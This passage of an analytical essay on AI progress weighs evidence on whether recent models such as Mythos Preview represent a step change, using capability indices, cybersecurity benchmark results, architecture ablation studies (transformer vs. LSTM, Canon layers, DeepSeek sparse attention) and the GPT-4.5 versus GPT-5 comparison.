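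An outside group gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to rediscover. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers called this a significant step up, but noted that the problem was well defined and unusually easy to check. They also cut the experiments short for lack of time, so Mythos Preview might have done better.

### Cybersecurity as a separate field

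Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides the strongest numerical evidence for a step change. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index of the same type as the ECI and fitted a line to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

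The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also said that Mythos Preview exceeded AISI's earlier cyber trends. The readings in *How good is Mythos?* range from exactly on trend to several months ahead.

Some early comparisons found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this partly to some testers having used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April.

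The other reason was that some tests were near their ceiling. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of security exercises, in all ten trials, so even a much better model could not have scored higher. On CyberGym, a set of known flaws in real software, it scored 83% against 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI reports a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts the gap from 16 points to 9, though Mythos Preview had not changed. The wide gaps between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared on newer and harder tests.

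Lewis's worry that an index can speed up because its benchmarks changed also applies to those newer tests. Choosing a field after seeing the scores creates another problem. If a model has a 5% chance of looking far ahead of trend in any one field through luck alone, its chance of doing so in at least one of ten independent fields is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An analyst who picks the field this way should therefore require a bigger lead. But Anthropic named cybersecurity in April, and some of Epoch AI's data came from benchmarks published later, so the seven months are partly a fresh test of an existing claim. That makes luck a less likely explanation for the lead in cybersecurity, but it doesn't show a lead in every field.

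Within cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a clear jump in developing exploits (working ways to take advantage of a known flaw) but could not establish one in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so the rise could reflect more searching as well as a more capable model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model, and their lead developer saw no sign that it found more than earlier AI tools had. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

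### Finishing a task and getting further

AISI's most striking result came from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. *How good is Mythos?* notes that no earlier model had finished it. Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps on average.

A small gain in reliability per step can make a model the "first to finish", even though that sounds like a difference in kind. Lewis made this argument about METR's longer tasks. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. A model that averages 16 steps then gets each step right about 95.3% of the time and finishes about one attempt in five. To finish three in ten, it needs 96.3%, only one percentage point more. With only ten attempts, luck could also account for the difference between one in five and three in ten.

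Real steps are not equally hard. If every earlier model got stuck at the same obstacle, this calculation understates the importance of getting past it. A record of where each attempt stopped could show whether there was such an obstacle, but the number of completed attempts can't.

Anthropic's later comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5 shows how much the scoring rule matters. It covers a test using the Firefox browser and ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for partial progress.

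| Test | Scoring rule | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Complete successes | 8.8% | 88.4% |
| Firefox | At least partial success | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| ExploitBench | Number of complete successes | 2 | 132 |
| ExploitBench | Average points out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.80 |

On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 is ten times as good if only complete success counts and 1.3 times as good if partial success counts too. Complete successes matter more to someone defending a network, because a half-finished attack may do no harm. Partial credit is better for measuring pace, because it includes progress made before the first complete success.

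When Anthropic ran Mythos Preview 250 times on the Firefox test, almost all its successes relied on the same two flaws, so the runs provide far fewer than 250 independent pieces of evidence. Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models after the testers removed those flaws.

### What produced the gain

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research, and gives several reasons for thinking that AI did not double the pace of progress. Staff said in interviews that they made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Employees who used Mythos Preview estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculates that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power. Help from the finished model also cannot explain how the company built it. Several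 early reports of major discoveries by the model proved less significant when colleagues checked them. Anthropic concedes that the interviews are its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, though it gave outside reviewers more detail.

This explanation addresses whether AI is accelerating its own development, a question in Anthropic's safety policy, but not which stage of the work changed. "Human research" could mean a new architecture, better data, a larger pre-training run or improved reinforcement learning. The system card says little more than that the model went through pre-training and then substantial post-training.

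The most common guess is that the model departed from the trend because of its size. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier larger than Opus, and speculation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pre-training. The essay also notes that the suggested training compute, about 10²⁷ calculations, is roughly what the industry's long-run trend predicts. That weakens the case for unusual scale, unless Anthropic had previously been below the industry trend.

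Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced and was only 1 point above the old AECI line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its extra size. The 4.8-point difference between the two models, about four months of progress, is a reasonable estimate of what Anthropic gained by moving to the larger tier. It is weaker evidence about the effect of size alone, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how else the models differ.

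If a larger tier gave a one-off gain, scores should jump and then rise at the old pace, whereas a lasting acceleration should produce a growing lead. The results since April fit a one-off jump better. Anthropic places Opus 4.8 on the old line and scores Mythos 5, from June, at 161.3. It scores Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, at 161.98, with an interval of 158.2 to 169.0, and describes it as roughly on the trend seen since Mythos Preview. But the score rose only 0.7 points in those three months, when even the old line predicts about 3. At 67.4 points a year it would have reached about 177, far outside the interval, and at 28.8 points a year about 168, just inside. Anthropic recalculates the whole index each time, so small differences between these scores mean little. The public series also may not include Anthropic's best work, because its August risk report discusses two further models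 that it doesn't plan to release.

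## What happens when only the architecture changes

Outsiders can't isolate the effect of architecture in a release such as Claude Mythos Preview, but researchers can in controlled experiments. They have tested models ranging from a few million parameters (the individual weights) to a DeepSeek model with 671 billion. A better design often had a larger effect on the computing resources needed to train or use a model than on its scores.

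### Removing one innovation at a time

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had made the training of language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, so that a developer in 2023 could match the performance of a 2012 method with 1/22,000 of the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a group at MIT tried to trace this gain to particular innovations.

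The researchers took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an alternative. For each version they retuned the learning rate, which sets how far a training step moves the weights, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) The results are compute-equivalent gains:

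| Change | Part of | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each block of the network instead of after it | Architecture | 1.87× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding, which tells the model where each token stands | Architecture | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, the function that shapes the signal inside a layer | Architecture | 1.17× |
| AdamW instead of SGD, the rule for updating the weights | Training | 1.67× |
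| A different schedule for the learning rate | Training | Under 1.05× |

Each change was worth less than a factor of 2. Together they were worth even less than the separate results suggest. When the researchers put back four older components at once, the transformer became less efficient by a factor of 1.33, although the separate losses multiply to 3.55. (A calculation from individual training runs, instead of fitted curves, gives 2.7, which still falls short.)

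In this case the ablations overstated the value of each component. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit that engine. Someone who tested old parts this way would conclude that every new part had been a huge improvement.

### An advantage that grows with compute

These small factors are far below 22,000. The largest gain the group found came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, and the size of that gain depended on how much compute the models had. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token.

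The gain from a new architecture can depend on scale. Suppose, for example, that an older design's loss falls with compute *C* as *C*^−0.05, and a newer design's as *C*^−0.06. To match the newer design's loss at compute *C*, the older one needs compute *C′* such that *C′*^−0.05 = *C*^−0.06. Then *C′* = *C*^1.2, so the newer design's advantage, *C′*/*C*, is *C*^0.2, which grows with *C*.

| Compute of newer design | Loss of both | Compute of older design | Advantage |
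|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.50 | 10⁶ | 10× |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.25 | 10¹² | 100× |

Each design is the same in both rows. The exponents differ by only 0.01, but the advantage grows tenfold because the models are bigger.

The MIT group trained LSTMs and transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss fell with training compute *C* as *C*^−0.067 for the LSTMs and *C*^−0.093 for the transformers. With those exponents, the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute needed for the same loss grows about sixfold each time the transformer's compute grows a hundredfold.

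| Point of comparison | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9× |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29× |
| Compute of a typical notable model in 2017 | 77× |
| Compute of a typical notable model in 2023 | 352× |

(The last row uses a transformer with older components and an older way of dividing compute between the size of the network and the amount of text.)

Replacing all the post-2017 components in a transformer, by contrast, only changed its exponent from −0.093 to −0.089. The researchers therefore treat those components as contributing a roughly constant factor at any scale. They also calculated that a better balance between network size and the amount of training text, which isn't an architectural change, contributed another factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute. In total they could account for 3,360× of the estimated 22,000×. Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated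 on a logarithmic scale, where the move from LSTM to transformer makes up 72% of the total and the better balance most of the rest.

The figures for 2017 and 2023 are extrapolations. The 2023 figure extends curves from tiny models to about 10²² calculations, roughly a million times the 10¹⁶ at which the researchers began to fit them. To test how much this matters, they made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ fixed. The total of 3,360 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The move to the transformer and the better balance still accounted for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so that conclusion is much firmer than any particular figure for the gain.

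The LSTM's tuning is the other weak point. The MIT group trained it with a well-tuned recipe, mostly from Melis and colleagues, and retuned the learning rate at many sizes. But hardly anyone has published work on how best to scale up an LSTM, whereas the field has spent years on the transformer. The group concedes that a more extensive hyperparameter search might narrow the gap or even change the exponents.

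If gains do depend on scale, a small test can lead a laboratory to reject a design that would do better at full scale. Suppose the newer design in the invented example starts at a disadvantage, with a loss of 1.1 × *C*^−0.06. Its loss is then higher than the older design's until *C* reaches 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A laboratory that compared the two at *C* = 1,000 would find a loss of 0.73 for the newer design and 0.71 for the older, and would drop the newer one. At *C* = 10¹⁰, the older design would need about 15 times as much compute to match it. The MIT group raises this possibility but gives no real example.

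Scale dependence can also make a single invention look like years of steady progress if developers keep spending more on compute. The researchers imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all of the same design, trained with increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about 2×. A steady rise in compute-equivalent gain is therefore poor evidence of a steady supply of new ideas.

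### A saving that noise can hide

A small experiment can also miss a gain that doesn't grow with scale, because the gain is smaller than the noise. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports such a case in *Physics of Language Models*. A lightweight addition to the transformer had almost no visible effect in one set of runs but a consistent effect in longer ones.

The addition, which he calls a Canon layer, passes information between neighbouring tokens. In an ordinary transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, even when a token needs only the word before it. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later repeats "Marie", the model has to find the token that followed the first "Marie" to predict "Curie". But "Curie" had not yet appeared when the model processed the first "Marie", so one layer must mark "Curie" as the token that came after "Marie" before a later layer can find the mark.

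A Canon layer makes such marks directly. Each token has a long list of numbers that represent it inside the network, and for every number *h* at position *t* the layer computes

*h′*(*t*) = *h*(*t*) + *w*₀*h*(*t*) + *w*₁*h*(*t*−1) + *w*₂*h*(*t*−2) + *w*₃*h*(*t*−3)

where training sets the four weights *w*. Suppose one of these numbers is 4 for "Marie" and 2 for "Curie", and that *w*₁ is 0.5 and the other weights are 0. The new value for "Curie" is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, half of which comes from "Marie". Allen-Zhu inserts such layers at four points in each block of the transformer. They add only 0.07 to 0.15% to the number of parameters.

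He trained eight pairs of transformers from scratch, at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair had the same text in the same order, the same random seed and the same training schedule. He ran every configuration at its two best learning rates, so that poor tuning would not handicap the ordinary model, and tested the base models before any post-training. The only other difference was that the models with Canon layers applied position encoding to just a quarter of the usual dimensions, because Canon layers do some of the same work. The experiment therefore measures the effect of both changes together.

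| Parameters | Training text | Average of 13 tests | MMLU | Training text saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

The gains in score are small. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers scored 0.8 points higher on the average and 1.8 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But it needed only about 72% of the training text to reach the ordinary model's final MMLU score, a reduction that Allen-Zhu rounds to 30%.

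In Allen-Zhu's earlier runs, which trained networks with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the improvement was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. The smallest networks in the table are the same size, so network size can't explain why the gain became visible in the later runs. Those runs used at least ten times as much text, but the text was also better, and Allen-Zhu says he can't tell whether the amount or the quality made the difference.

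### Why the curves were more reliable than the final scores

Architecture papers usually report one score per model, taken when training stops. In these runs, the MMLU score fluctuated by 2 to 3 points between consecutive checkpoints, more than the 1.8-point gain at the largest size. Stopping a little earlier or later could have doubled the apparent gain or removed it. Plotting scores throughout training shows whether one model was consistently ahead.

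The saving compares how many tokens the two models need to reach the same score. If the ordinary model ends with a score of 60.6 after *T* tokens, and the model with Canon layers first reaches 60.6 after *t* tokens, the saving is 1 − *t*/*T*. Scores rise slowly late in training, so a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in tokens. The 1.3-billion-parameter runs on 2 trillion tokens had the smallest MMLU gain in the table, 1.3 points, and the largest saving, 37%.

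This way of measuring has its own weakness. A bumpy curve can touch a target early by luck, which makes the saving look too large. Allen-Zhu checked for this by smoothing the curves of the Canon models, and at 8 billion parameters the saving stayed between 25.5 and 28.1%. Moving the target score up or down by a point gave 26.5 to 33.9%. The smallest models were less stable, with savings of 21 to 46% when the target moved. The consistency of the results is better evidence than any one percentage. On the average of 13 tests, the model with Canon layers won all eight pairs, and even its worst run beat the best ordinary run in each setting. If the layers did nothing and the pairs were independent, eight wins out of eight would have a probability of 1 in 256. (The pairs share some data and a random seed, so the true figure is less impressive.)

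Any claimed saving of 30% warrants caution. Inventors of new optimisers, the rules for updating weights, have claimed savings of 29 to 50%, but Wen and colleagues found at most 9% at 1.2 billion parameters after properly tuning the older one. Allen-Zhu's ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia trained on the same data with the same budget, so his result probably doesn't come from a neglected baseline. But he designed the Canon layers himself, and an independent replication would be stronger evidence than any of his own checks. He has released the code and the 16 transformer models, though a single run at the largest size costs about $100,000.

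The extra layers also take time to run. An early implementation made each training step about 13% slower, so training on 30% less text saved only about 20% of the time. Newer software cut the slowdown to 2 or 3% in a test on a different model, so most of the 30% saving may remain.

Saving 28% of training text is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4, or five to seven weeks of ordinary progress at the growth rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Canon layers are therefore a refinement, judged by the size of the gain. A developer could use them to train a slightly better model, or to train one of the same quality for less money. The second option might be more attractive for the largest training runs.

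### What an average score can hide

Allen-Zhu also trained 48 linear models, which, like the LSTM, carry forward a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every token. Two of the three linear designs with Canon layers had slightly higher average scores across 13 tests than the transformer with Canon layers at every size.

A much simpler test gave the opposite result. The models read five sentences that each stated a person's year of birth, and then had to give one of the years. With no other text, every model scored at least 99%. When the sentences were mixed with about 2,000 tokens of unrelated text from Wikipedia, both 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed above 97%, while the best linear model of that size fell to 68%. The 13 tests barely measure this weakness because they mostly test knowledge stored during training. A popular retrieval test also misses most of it, because the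 sentence the model has to find is about a "magic number" and stands out from the text around it.

The linear models also show that a comparison can mislead about why a score rose even when only one component changes. Two of them, GLA5 and GDN2, differ only in their memory. GLA5 adds each new item to a slowly fading memory, while GDN2 first checks what its memory already returns and then stores only the correction. Without the additional Canon layers, GDN2 scored higher at every size, by up to 1.1 points. With Canon layers in both, the difference shrank to 0.3 points or less, and GLA5 was ahead at 1.3 billion parameters. Much of GDN2's original advantage apparently came from its memory passing information between neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do more directly.

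Some small experiments did detect the difference. Allen-Zhu had first found the benefit of Canon layers in networks of under 100 million parameters, which he trained on artificial tasks. In one of these, the model had to follow a chain of several links to find an answer. The runs cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the large ones, and they predicted several of the later results, including the near-tie between the two linear designs. They worked because the training data contained many examples of the skill being tested, so the models learned it well enough for differences to appear. Models trained on ordinary web text may not learn a skill that well. On a question that needed just two steps, most of the large models did no better than chance, so their scores couldn't show which architecture was better at it. A cheap test can therefore detect a difference between architectures if it targets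 the right skill, though success on an artificial task doesn't guarantee a benefit in ordinary use.

### Sparse attention in a full-size model

DeepSeek ran a comparison at commercial scale in September 2025. It took V3.1-Terminus, the last version of its V3.1 model, changed the type of attention and released the result as V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek says it "deliberately aligned the training configurations" of the two models to isolate the effect of the change.

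The purpose was to reduce the computation needed for long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every token before it. Doubling the length of a text doubles both the number of tokens and the average number of tokens before each one, so the number of comparisons grows fourfold. This growth is written as *O*(*L*²), where *L* is the length of the text.

The technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025), describes a method called DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which replaces the full comparison with two steps:

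1. A small component, the "lightning indexer", gives every earlier token a rough relevance score.
2. The model's main attention then works only on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

The indexer has several "heads", each of which measures how well an earlier token matches the current one. It sets negative matches to zero, multiplies each match by a weight and adds up the results. If two heads find matches of 3 and −2, with weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but each score takes little compute because the indexer has few heads and calculates at low precision. At the model's full context length of 131,072 tokens, the more compute-intensive main attention processes only 2,048 tokens, or 1 in 64. For a text shorter than 2,048 tokens, the indexer selects every token, so the main attention does the same amount of computation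 as it would without selection.

DeepSeek built the new model from a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus. It first froze everything except the indexer, which it trained on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate how the existing attention distributed its weight. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens so that it could adapt to using only part of the text. For post-training, DeepSeek reports using the same procedure, algorithm and data as for V3.1-Terminus.

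The match is close but not perfect. V3.2-Exp was trained on the additional 944 billion tokens, and the technical report describes no control model that had the same extra training with the old attention. The extra training might have raised some scores and hidden a small loss from the sparse attention. The report also says that V3.2-Exp, unlike earlier DeepSeek models, had a single combined stage of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't make clear whether V3.1-Terminus had one too.

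### Small gains and small losses

The technical report compares the two models on 14 tests:

| Test | Subject | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without tools** | | | | |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 80.7 | 79.9 | −0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 21.7 | 19.8 | −1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 74.9 | 74.1 | −0.8 |
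| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 88.4 | 89.3 | +0.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | Mathematics | 86.1 | 83.6 | −2.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Competitive programming | 2046 | 2121 | +75 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 76.1 | 74.5 | −1.6 |
| **With tools** | | | | |
| BrowseComp | Web research | 38.5 | 40.1 | +1.6 |
| BrowseComp-zh | Web research in Chinese | 45.0 | 47.9 | +2.9 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 96.8 | 97.1 | +0.3 |
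| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 68.4 | 67.8 | −0.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software repair | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Terminal-bench | Command line | 36.7 | 37.7 | +1.0 |

Seven scores rose, six fell and one stayed the same. Leaving out Codeforces, which uses a different scale, the average change was −0.1 points. DeepSeek gives no margins of error, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs on SWE-bench Verified varied by at least 2.2 points, and most of the changes here are smaller than that. The scores support the claim that the new attention mechanism did no substantial harm, but they are too imprecise to show whether it helped or hurt on any particular test.

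The changes follow a slight pattern, with five of the eight scores without tools falling and five of the six with tools rising. In a table caption in its technical report, DeepSeek attributes three of the losses, on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and HMMT 2025, to V3.2-Exp writing fewer reasoning tokens than its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. The gap reportedly closed when DeepSeek used checkpoints saved earlier in training that wrote about as many tokens as V3.1-Terminus.

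This explanation is plausible, since longer reasoning often raises scores on hard questions and the reward in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning penalizes length. But there is little evidence for it. *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives neither the token counts nor the checkpoints' scores for the three tests, and it plots accuracy and output length during training only for two other tests, BrowseComp and SWE-bench Verified. An intermediate checkpoint also differs from the final model in other ways besides answer length, and with differences this small, a gap could close by chance. The explanation in the caption also doesn't cover the losses on LiveCodeBench and Aider-Polyglot.

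A better check would be to run both finished models with several token budgets and compare their scores at equal lengths. If the scores matched at each length, sparse attention had not reduced accuracy for a given amount of reasoning. The comparison still wouldn't explain why V3.2-Exp reasons more briefly. The new attention might have led reinforcement learning towards shorter answers, in which case the losses would be an indirect effect of the architecture. Or the shorter answers might be an accident of that training run, and a repeat might not produce them.

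The tests in the table are also not the ones most likely to expose a fault in sparse attention, because discarding all but 2,048 tokens is riskiest when a question depends on details scattered through a very long text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper on the next version, cites independent tests of this kind with previously unavailable questions. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and was consistently ahead on Fiction.liveBench, which uses long stories. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from anonymous models, the two had closely matched ratings on 10 November 2025. These results make a hidden loss on long texts less likely, but they don't show that sparse attention improves the use of such texts, because the extra training consisted of long sequences and could have produced the same gain.

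On 17 November, seven weeks after the release, DeepSeek announced that its demonstration code had contained an error in how the indexer handled token positions, which might have made the model perform worse. Outsiders who checked the result with the earlier code and found a drop in performance could have wrongly blamed the architecture.

### What the change bought

At long context, the savings were large. DeepSeek estimated the costs from its own service, at a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate figures per million tokens:

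| Position in the text | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | $0.60 | $0.10 | 83% |
| 128,000 tokens | $2.30 | $0.30 | 87% |

Between these two positions, the cost rose by $1.70 for the old model and by $0.20 for the new one, V3.2-Exp. The new model's cost still rises because its indexer has to score more tokens as the text gets longer. Part of the saving comes from DeepSeek's improved software rather than the change in attention.

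DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than 50% on the day of the release. Price is a weaker measure than cost, because a company can lower its prices to attract customers. The cut was also smaller than the savings at long context, as expected if many requests are short and gain little from sparse attention.

V3.2-Exp would show no progress on a chart of benchmark scores over time, but the cost of working with a 128,000-token document fell almost eightfold from the previous version. Users who send short questions would notice little difference, while those who work with large codebases or long documents could afford tasks that had been too expensive. An index of benchmark scores, such as the ECI, can't measure this kind of advance.

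A more efficient architecture can lead to higher scores later, if the developer uses the saved compute for more training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the inefficiency of ordinary attention on long sequences as an obstacle to effective post-training. V3.2 has exactly the same architecture as V3.2-Exp, so the architecture can't directly explain any improvement over it. V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of the compute used for pre-training, and DeepSeek reports that the model performs about as well as GPT-5. The new attention may have made the extra post-training practical, but DeepSeek doesn't report a run with the old attention and the same budget, which would show how much the change mattered.

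## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the part played by scale

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Before GPT-5, it had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT than for the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 performed better on many useful tasks, such as coding. Because the two models differ in more than scale, comparing them doesn't isolate how much scale matters.

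### How much compute each model took

OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as bigger than GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time. As *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* notes, the company did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data or the training methods. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said that the training needed more than one cluster of machines and was "aiming for another 10x jump". Outsiders have to estimate the rest:

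| Basis of the estimate | GPT-4.5's training compute (calculations) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's table of large models | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Number of chips and length of training | 1.1 to 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The last row combines Epoch AI's ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 90 to 165 days with an assumed sustained speed of 3.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second per chip, about a third of the peak. The lowest estimate is the least useful here, because Epoch AI apparently worked it out backwards from the model's benchmark scores. In a check on models with known compute, that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also assumes the usual relation between compute and scores, which is what is in question here.

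Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-5. Its circumstantial case starts with the reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024, which let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million and still spends $2 million on post-training, so the total falls about ninefold. OpenAI could have applied the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on large models are slow and expensive, good post-training data takes time to collect, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

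The claim covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. If a larger model generated some of GPT-5's training data, that model's compute arguably also belongs in the total.

### A large gain over GPT-4.5, but not over the trend

GPT-4.5 scores about 138 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5 scores 150. At 14 points a year, a 12-point gain would take ten months. OpenAI made it in just over five, so by this comparison GPT-5 is a step change.

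But GPT-4.5 was about 6 points below the trend line for reasoning models at release. Epoch AI drew that line with later data. It reaches about 150 in August 2025, so GPT-5 was a refinement compared with the best models of the time. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's time horizon, as measured by METR, was 25 times GPT-4's, which was also in line with the long-term trend.

GPT-4.5's results are consistent with scale still working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, released within eight months of one another, to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, it did at least as well as that estimate predicts. Its problem was competition from other companies' models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5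 as worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

If Epoch AI is right about the compute, OpenAI made a better model without a bigger final training run. But post-training may not have produced the whole gain. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers and GPT-4.5 can't, so they also differ in compute per answer. OpenAI also had nearly two years after GPT-4.5's October 2023 knowledge cutoff to find newer or better data for GPT-5. The architecture may have changed too. Isolating the effect of reasoning training would require two models that are more alike in these other respects.

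### Reasoning training in units of compute

Epoch AI compared GPT-4o and o1 to estimate the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. It assumed that o1 was GPT-4o plus reasoning training, with less than 20% more training compute. To estimate the gain on a test, it fitted an S-shaped curve to the pre-training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT series, used the curve to find the compute that would give o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute.

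Suppose the curve gives 50% at GPT-4o's compute, 73% at ten times as much and 88% at a hundred times as much. A reasoning version that scores 73% has a gain of 10, one that scores 80% has a gain of about 24, and one that scores 88% has a gain of about 100. Near the top of the curve, a difference of a few points in the score changes the gain several-fold.

The gain of about 9 for o1 on GPQA Diamond was typical. Epoch AI estimates the gain from early reasoning models at around 10 across three mathematics and science tests. The estimates for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

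The gain from reasoning varies between tests. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. The analysts suspect, but are not sure, that tests with images or creative writing are harder to train for than mathematics, where answers can be checked. Yet reasoning models also do better on VPCT, a test with images, and several beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. Some of the variation may come from the method of converting scores into compute, because the same rise in score counts as more compute on a test where scores rise more slowly as compute grows.

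The method probably understates the gain in one respect, because the curve attributes all of the improvement in OpenAI's later GPT models to compute, even though they also had better training methods. That makes compute look more effective than it is, so the reasoning model seems to have saved less of it. The method also doesn't separate the effect of what the model learned from the effect of the extra tokens it writes.

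### Score plotted against tokens

Epoch AI switched off extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the sources of the Claude gain, and credited about half to training and half to longer reasoning. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord objects that the comparison still isn't fair, because the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one even without extended thinking. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he therefore plotted Epoch AI's scores against the number of tokens in each answer.

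Call the older model's score *b* and its average length *n*₀. Let *f*(*n*) be the newer model's score at length *n*, and *n*₁ its greatest length. The total gain then splits into two parts:

*f*(*n*₁) − *b* = [*f*(*n*₀) − *b*] + [*f*(*n*₁) − *f*(*n*₀)]

The first bracket is the gain at equal output length, which Ord attributes to reinforcement learning (RL), and the second is the gain from longer output. Ord estimates *f*(*n*₀) by extending the newer model's trend back to the older model's output length.

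The trend is close to a straight line when each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the tokens by the same factor. On Mock AIME, 100 times as many tokens raise the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. Thirty times as many tokens should then be worth 30 × log₁₀ 30, or about 44 points. Ord's chart gives 45:

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
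|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
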